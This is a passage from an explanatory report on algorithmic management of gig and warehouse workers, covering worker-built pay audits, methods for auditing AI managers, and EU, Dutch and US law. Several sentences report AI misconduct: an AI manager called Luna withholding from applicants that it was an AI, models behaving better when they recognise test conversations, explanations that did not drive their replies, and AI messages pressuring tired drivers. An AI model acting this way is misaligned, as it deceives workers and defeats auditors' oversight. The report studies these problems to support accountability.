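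Uber used the anonymised data from the Consumer Reports study to work out who the volunteers were, and identified three errors in the data collection. Correcting them made the study more accurate and lowered the median gap from 49.8 percent to 42.4 percent. But a driver who joins a test of Uber's pay has more to lose from being recognised than a passenger does. Auditors could give the raw records to an independent reviewer and publish only totals.

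### What workers' own tools have found

*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the Shipt Calculator, which the two researchers built with workers at Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target. Shipt used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the customer's bill, or $12.50 for a $100 order. In 2020 it moved to an undisclosed formula that it called fairer. Workers texted screenshots of their pay to the Calculator, which read the figures and worked out what the old formula would have paid.

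The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. On average the new formula paid 57 cents more per order, but 41 percent of the workers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10 percent. The same people tended to lose week after week. A company could truthfully report that average pay had gone up without disclosing these losses.

The workers had joined through an organising campaign, so the 41 percent may not hold for Shipt's whole workforce. The comparison for each order is still sound, because the old formula was public. If an AI manager had always set the workers' pay, they would have no old formula to compare against, but they could start saving their records, which would at least show the effect of later changes.

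A second tool began with a suspicion of steering among members of a Colorado union, who thought ride-hail companies stopped drivers from completing quests and similar bonuses. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains why the union and the researchers didn't test this. Offers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is at the wheel, so drivers could not safely take a screenshot of each one. Asking passengers what they had paid could lead to complaints and deactivation. The researchers instead used a payroll data service to collect trip records, with drivers' permission, and measured Uber's share of the fare.

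Across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, Uber kept 30 percent on average. Drivers who answered a survey guessed 55 percent, but the true figure for them was 33 percent. An audit is more believable when it contradicts the people it is meant to help, though the organisers found the averages less useful than examples of rides where Uber kept 80 percent or more. Calacci and colleagues left out rides on which Uber lost money, which makes its average share look larger.

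Internet Health Report (2022) describes another tool, Gig Box, which tracks shifts and locations across several delivery apps and calculates pay after expenses. The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, based at Princeton, helps workers pool such records and audit a company without its cooperation, according to Waag's *The Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO)*. In Britain, Binns and colleagues relied on drivers' legal right to their data.

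These tools mostly measure pay and record little about what the app told workers before they made a decision. They are also poor at detecting jobs a worker was never offered. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a freelancer may have no work because of falling demand, clients' choices, a change to her profile or a decision by the platform. To tell these apart, a reviewer needs dated records of her ranking and of the jobs available at the time, which only the platform has. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) had the same problem. It found that ride-hail drivers' hourly pay varied with race and ethnicity, among other factors, but could not separate discrimination from other causes without the platforms' data.

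### What the operator was trying to achieve

Software can keep tired people at work even if its operator never told it to. Suppose the operator tests two messages on drivers who are about to log off. The first keeps them driving for another 12 minutes on average, at $11 an hour, and the second for 4 minutes, at $19 an hour. If the operator keeps whichever message adds more driving time, it will choose the first. That choice favours longer hours at lower pay, even if the wording is friendly and the instructions say "support drivers".

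An inspector should therefore ask for records of the trials the operator used to choose which version went live, including the versions it rejected. For an AI manager, the inspector also needs the standing instructions, any rewards used in training and the measures the operator uses to judge the agent.

The operator can reply that driving time was only one of dozens of measures it tracks. Its past decisions are a good check on that claim. If hourly earnings fell in several trials and the company launched the feature anyway, it evidently gave earnings little weight. A company could reach a decision in conversation and leave no record, so the absence of incriminating documents is weaker evidence than their presence.

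### Telling workers and switching the feature off

In a disclosure test, the operator shows a random group of workers a plain explanation beside the prompt. For drivers, it might read, "We show this total because it encourages people to keep driving. You get no bonus for reaching it." If these drivers keep driving less often than those who see only the prompt, the prompt's effect depended partly on drivers not knowing its purpose.

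Any extra text might make people stop and think, so a third group should see a neutral notice of the same length. A union could run a rougher version by explaining the feature to a random half of its members and comparing their hours with the other half's, though members would probably talk to each other, which would shrink the difference.

A feature may still be steering drivers who keep responding to it after it has been explained to them. Mason kept chasing Lyft's bonuses although she understood how they worked, and a driver behind on her rent may comply with anything that might earn her a fare. Drivers have also asked for more than explanations. In design sessions reported in *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers* (Zhang, Boltz and colleagues, 2022), ride-hail drivers proposed setting incentives jointly with the platform. A driver who had helped choose a target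 would already know its purpose.

A withdrawal test measures what the feature does to people's work and lives. The operator switches it off for a random group and compares that group with everyone else on hours, injuries, regret, and hourly earnings after costs, with waiting time counted as work. Someone independent could ask about regret a week later. Hourly earnings and regret matter more than total earnings, which an operator may cite in the feature's defence, because almost anything that shortens the working day lowers the total.

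Injuries are hard to study because they are uncommon. If 6 workers in 100 are injured in a year, as at Amazon, a trial would need about 23,000 workers in each group for a year to detect a 10% drop in the injury rate. Only a very large employer could run that trial. A smaller one could measure sudden braking or items handled per hour, which change more often but are less certain signs of harm.

More hours don't prove manipulation either. A useful shift planner and a misleading prompt could both keep drivers out for an extra half hour, and the withdrawal test alone might not distinguish them. The evidence of manipulation would be much stronger if drivers stayed out less once they knew the purpose, earned less in the added time and later regretted it.

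### When every message is new

A few screenshots were enough to show what Uber's log-off message said, but when a language model writes a new message each time, an auditor has to estimate how often the messages pressure workers. If 1 conversation in 100 includes pressure, a person who reads 100 conversations has about a 37 percent chance of seeing no example. Reading about 300 reduces that chance to 5 percent. Pressure aimed only at workers in debt would be even rarer in a random sample, so auditors should sample those workers separately.

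Readers also have to decide what counts as pressure. They could agree beforehand on categories, such as guilt, false urgency or a reminder of a family expense, and classify the messages without knowing who received them. De Freitas and colleagues sorted the companions' replies into six tactics, but an AI manager's messages would need a different list. A warning that a worker is about to miss the rent could be considerate or coercive, depending on what she had asked.

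Test accounts may mislead in two ways. A newly created driver account has no personal details, such as unpaid bills or a daughter's birthday, for the model to mention. The model may also recognise an artificial conversation and behave better than it does with real workers, even if no one designed it to. Randomly chosen conversations from real shifts avoid both problems, and so does a withdrawal test, since it is run on people doing their ordinary jobs.

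In other respects an AI manager is easier to audit than a human one, because its operator can keep every instruction and conversation, while a foreman's spoken remarks leave no record. Luna's logs let Andon Labs count the late arrivals it had missed. Workers can also collect evidence more easily if the app lets them scroll back through the chat, whereas a trip offer vanishes after 15 seconds.

An auditor with access to the model can also replay a conversation with one fact changed. For example, if a driver told the model that she was tired and her rent was late, the auditor can run that conversation several hundred times as it happened and several hundred times without the mention of rent, then count how often the model encourages her to continue in each version. With about 290 runs of each version, the auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent. Nobody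 could repeat a conversation with a human manager this way. The operator might object that the live system had other information, so the replay must include the same instructions, stored notes and model version.

The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, as the post in Luna's name showed. When asked why it urged a driver to stay, a language model can give a sensible reason that had no effect on its reply.

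Reading the logs intrudes on workers' privacy, because they may have told the software about their debts, illnesses or plans to join a union. If the operator reads the logs, the audit becomes another form of surveillance. An outside reviewer could remove names and search only the moments when workers refused or tried to stop, but someone would still have to make the operator hand over all the logs.

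## What laws and developers' rules require, and what they have changed

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organise paid work on request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It has a chapter on algorithmic management and requires EU countries to let their courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

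The directive makes it easier for a driver to claim that she is an employee. If she points to facts that indicate direction and control, as her country's law defines them, the court presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The court must go by how the work actually happens, including the use of automated systems, whatever the contract calls it.

National law still defines control, so the presumption doesn't settle whether steering counts as control. Courts already disagree about Uber. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a lawyer's commentary, notes that Britain's Supreme Court gave drivers the minimum wage in 2021, largely because Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. France's top court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected a union's claim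 that all of Uber's drivers were employees, according to Eurofound (2026). If a company can win such cases by changing its app, the presumption gives it another reason to replace penalties with bonuses and status tiers.

The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data while they are off work. It also bans them from using such systems to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer traits such as health or ethnic origin. The bans apply from recruitment onward, even if the worker consents.

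A platform must also give each worker a plain written account of its automated systems by their first working day. The account must cover the main factors behind automated decisions, their relative importance, and how the worker's own data or behaviour affects those decisions. Workers can have their data, including ratings, sent directly to a third party, which would help with audits like those drivers have organised themselves.

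Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. But the right to review does not cover "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation, a group that may include some self-employed drivers.

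Most of these rules protect everyone who works through a platform, whatever their employment status. But the ban on using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers protects only employees, including people a court reclassifies as employees. The directive doesn't define undue pressure. Fines for breaking the rules on data, disclosure and human review can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, the same limit as in EU privacy law. Each country sets its own penalties for undue pressure.

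### Four countries out of 27

Workers generally can't rely on an EU directive against a company until their government has written it into national law. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to do this for the platform work directive. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, that all the others had missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive.

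Germany had not even published a draft. Its upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to produce one and suggested making food delivery platforms employ their couriers directly, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) in *Employees without Employers*. On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for being late. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. But that directive had been due in 2021, so a government can be years late before it is fined.

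The directive also leaves out ordinary employers. In a Commission survey published in October 2026, 42 percent of small and medium-sized firms said they used AI or algorithmic management. The Commission plans to cover such firms in a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet proposed the act at the end of November, though the responsible commissioner hoped to do so in early December.

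The International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labour agency, adopted its first treaty on platform work in 2026. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to do so.

### What drivers have won through privacy law

Ride-hail drivers have won cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they seriously affect someone.

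In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that British and Portuguese drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hail company. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's decisions to deactivate drivers. The court found this review little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London. An employer can't satisfy the law by having someone approve whatever the software proposes. At Andon Labs, people reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker and had supplied much of the reasoning themselves, so their review was more than symbolic.

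The court treated several other decisions as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers on the probability of fraud. It also ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set their pay, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Uber could not withhold the explanation by claiming it was a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). It also could not supply the data as PDF files, which are hard to analyse. WageIndicator's *April 2023* says the court required a commonly used electronic format.

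Drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. The daily penalty comes to less than €1.5 million a year, which a company of Uber's size could easily afford.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber, of €825 million. The French data protection authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) says no human had any part in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in deactivations for low ratings. When Wood wrote in 2021, outsiders could not tell whether Uber's software acted alone, but the regulator concluded that it did for these decisions.

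The violations lasted from 2018 to 2022. *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that humans now review its decisions. Uber is appealing the fine. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that three earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved. Uber may have changed its policies because of the law, but a human rights group complained to CNIL on behalf of more than 170 drivers back in 2020, and a driver who wrongly lost her account then gets nothing from the fine.

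In a newer case, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange sued Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026 on behalf of about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The foundation argues that Uber illegally lets software set pay and allocate work based on profiles of drivers, and it wants damages and an order to stop. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). In a statement published by TaxiPoint, the foundation's director, James Farrar, also objects to how Uber uses technology "to monitor and influence drivers’ behaviour". The legal claim is mainly about pay and work allocation, which are easier to challenge under the GDPR than badges or prompts.

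CNIL has also enforced privacy law in warehouses. In December 2023 it fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, partly for using three measures based on data from workers' scanners. One flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last. The other two recorded gaps of one to ten minutes and gaps of more than ten minutes. CNIL objected that workers might have to justify even very short breaks. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed.

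Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can satisfy privacy law and still set an unreasonable pace. A company that collected only each worker's hourly total, told workers it was doing so and deleted the data after a week would have a good defence under the GDPR, however high it set the target.

### The AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, the act therefore requires more than hidden influence.

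The act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover an AI manager that infers from a typed message that a worker is upset.

Under the EU AI Act, AI that screens job applicants, evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour counts as high-risk and is subject to duties such as human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. They don't apply to some scheduling and monitoring software, which is too simple to meet the act's definition of AI.

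### American rules on quotas and deception

The United States has no equivalent of the directive. California has regulated warehouse quotas since 2022 and New York since 2023. Large warehouse employers in both states must describe each quota in writing and may not enforce one that prevents workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet. Workers can ask for records of their own speed. In New York they can also ask for combined figures for similar workers, which might help them find out whether colleagues who play Amazon's games have raised the target.

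In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner said this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. If that view stands, an employer can't avoid the law by basing a worker's target on coworkers' performance. The law doesn't limit how high a quota can be, as long as workers can take their breaks and work safely.

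California's legislature then passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on such a system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the bill's notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. The state's privacy agency has adopted narrower rules. From January 2027, they require businesses to give notice before using technology in place of human judgement for decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal.

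The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has acted against gig companies that mislead workers about pay. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million over claims that it had used delivery drivers' tips to cover part of the pay it had promised them. In 2024 Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million. According to the agency, Lyft had advertised hourly earnings that only its best-paid drivers made. It had also offered "guaranteed" sums for completing a set number of rides, but had not made clear that it would pay only the difference between the guarantee and what the driver earned. Many drivers thought the sum was a bonus on top of their fares.

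### Three cases

Three examples show how these rules would apply to steering. The first is the quest from an earlier section, which pays $90 for 60 trips in a week and nothing for fewer. The second is a personalised offer of £19 for an airport trip, for which the platform would offer a choosier driver £22. In the third, a tired driver wants to stop, and the app's assistant reminds her of the birthday present she hopes to buy her daughter. The table gives the most likely reading of each rule, since courts have not yet applied most of them to cases like these.

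| Rule | Quest | Personalised offer | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive: disclosure | Only if software chooses who gets it | Must explain how her behaviour affects pay | Must disclose the type of decision, but perhaps not the purpose |
| Directive: banned data | Allowed | Allowed unless it uses a banned trait | Unclear |
| Directive: human decision | Not required | Not required | Not required |
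| Directive: undue pressure | Only if it endangers employees | Unlikely to apply | Could apply to employees |
| GDPR: automated decisions | Unlikely to apply | In dispute in Amsterdam | Unlikely to apply |
| AI Act: manipulation and exploitation | Unlikely to apply | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm |
| US law on deception | Only if the terms mislead | Only if the company misdescribes pay | Only if it misleads |

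A quest with clear terms is legal under nearly all of these rules, which fits the view that such a quest is persuasion. An employee might challenge a quest that she could complete only by driving 14 hours a day. The Lyft case suggests that regulators will look mainly at the wording of the offer.

The European Union's directive requires platforms to explain how workers' behaviour affects decisions about their pay, so a platform that pays less to drivers who rarely refuse offers has to disclose this. It may then continue the practice. The directive's list of banned data also leaves out debts and income. In DiDi's model, contests had larger effects on drivers who rented their cars, and the list would not stop a European platform from using that finding.

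The AI Act covers the exploitation of people's economic situation only where it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A driver who loses £3 on one trip is not significantly harmed, but over a thousand such trips the loss is £3,000. No court has yet decided whether to add up such losses when assessing harm.

Applied to the assistant's message, the ban on emotional data has an odd result. When a driver says she is exhausted and anxious, the ban, read literally, stops the software from using that remark to keep her on the road, but it may also stop the software from using it to suggest she go home. The birthday present is not a mood or a health problem. It might count as part of a private conversation, though the directive's examples are exchanges with other workers and their representatives, not chats with the company's own software.

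The platform may not have to reveal why it sent the message. The directive requires it to state the aim of systems that monitor workers, but the list of required disclosures for systems that make decisions doesn't include their aim. A platform could disclose everything on that list without revealing that it chose the wording that kept drivers working longest.

The rule on undue pressure fits this message best, but it doesn't cover contractors, whom apps steer most often. Platforms steer contractors because giving them orders could make them employees in law. To use the rule, a driver would first have to prove that she is an employee, and the company could then assign her shifts instead of steering her.

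### Who employs a person hired by an AI

Andon Labs formally employs the people Luna and Mona manage. It is less clear who has hired the worker on RentAHuman, where AI agents post tasks for people. JURIST explains that an agent has no legal identity, so it can't sign a contract or be sued. The worker's contract could instead be with the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, or the website.

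The account holder is usually the best candidate for the responsible party. If a shop's software automatically reorders milk, the shop owner owes the dairy the money. By the same reasoning, whoever set an agent to work is responsible for the people it hires, even if the agent chose a task that its owner never saw. The worker may still not know who that owner is. RentAHuman can hold the payment in advance, which protects the worker's fee but doesn't help if she is hurt on the job.

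Similarly, the directive defines both a platform and an intermediary as "a natural or legal person", so an AI agent can't be either. When a court finds that someone is an employee, national law must clearly identify who has the employer's duties. RentAHuman itself might count as a platform for work done in the EU, since it organises paid tasks online. The operator of a site that only displayed profiles could argue more strongly that it doesn't organise work.

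Detailed instructions don't by themselves make a worker an employee, though JURIST argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. A customer can tell a plumber exactly which tap to replace without becoming his employer. Someone an agent pays $20 to photograph one shop front is probably a contractor too, however detailed the instructions. She would have a much better claim to be an employee if the agent sent her to a new address every half hour, tracked her route and rated her promptness.

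Companies already use other firms to distance themselves from the people their software directs. Food delivery platforms in Germany, for example, use subcontractors, a practice Bronowicka and Kocher support banning. The directive requires countries to give subcontracted workers the same protection as those hired directly, where appropriate by making the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable. This requirement would also help workers if a company hired a start-up whose AI agent hired them.

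### What developers' rules add

The companies that make language models publish rules for how the models should behave, and these rules apply in every country where businesses use the models. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its rules, called the Model Spec, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the Model Spec, faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want.

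When an AI manages people, the employer normally writes its instructions. A driver who chats with an assistant is at least its user, but a barista who gets an email from an AI manager hasn't chosen to use the model, and it may be serving someone whose interests conflict with hers. Honesty and human agency are good reasons for the model not to deceive or pressure her, but they don't make it act on her behalf.

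Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets a business limit what Claude does for users but not turn Claude against them, for example by having it manipulate them with false urgency. Claude should be honest and considerate toward other people, such as the opposing side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. If Claude negotiated pay for an employer, a worker could therefore expect it not to lie to her, but she could not expect it to tell her that the employer would have paid more.

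These rules prohibit some things that employment law doesn't. A false claim that demand is high would break them even if it caused too little harm for the AI Act to cover it. But models don't always act as their makers intend, and the rules leave gaps. Luna, which ran on a Claude model, chose not to tell some applicants that it was an AI. A rule that a model must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks wouldn't clearly prevent this, because applicants who assume they are speaking to a person have no reason to ask.

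Enforcement is also up to the developer. A worker who suspects that an AI manager has broken the rules has no contract with its developer and can't see the manager's instructions. If the developer intervenes, the employer can switch to another company's model or run an open one on its own computers. Because an employer determined to pressure its staff can get around developers' rules, they are most useful as a default that stops an AI manager from becoming manipulative by accident.

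### Costs, flexibility and measured effects

Uber's main objection to employment status is that fares would rise and drivers would lose their freedom to choose when to work. Some drivers agree and supported the company in the Amsterdam case. Chen and colleagues' estimate of the value of flexible hours also supports the concern about losing them. Employment law doesn't forbid flexible hours, but a company that has to pay for waiting time would probably limit how many drivers can log on at once, which would take away some of their flexibility.

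Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees. Deliveroo left the country in 2021, soon after a new law presumed couriers to be employees, though it also had a weak market position. Glovo kept using self-employed couriers for years before it began moving them onto employment contracts in 2025. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Neither company's response shows how couriers' hours or incomes changed overall, because couriers who lost work would be missing from the payroll.

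Complying with rules on algorithmic management should cost platforms much less than giving workers employment status. If a reviewer needs half an hour to check a suspension and costs €40 an hour, ten thousand reviews a year would cost €200,000. Speed is the harder problem. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, a platform wants to suspend the driver at once, but the directive requires a human to make that decision. Uber can afford to keep staff on duty all night, but a small courier company may find it difficult.

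Firms might recover the cost of consulting workers about new software. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Germany has a long tradition of works councils, so firms elsewhere might find it harder to get the same result.

Courts have directly changed at least some of the ways these systems steer workers. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking system illegally penalised couriers by reducing their access to shifts when they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system was much like the German badges, so a feature presented as a reward can still be illegal if people lose it for exercising a right.

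The effects of New York's minimum pay rule are still better measured than those of any of the rules on algorithms. No published study appears to have compared wrongful deactivations before and after the Amsterdam rulings, or injuries before and after California's quota law. The directive could produce some of the missing evidence, because it requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers. Platforms must give the results to workers' representatives, and to workers and regulators who ask, but don't have to publish them.
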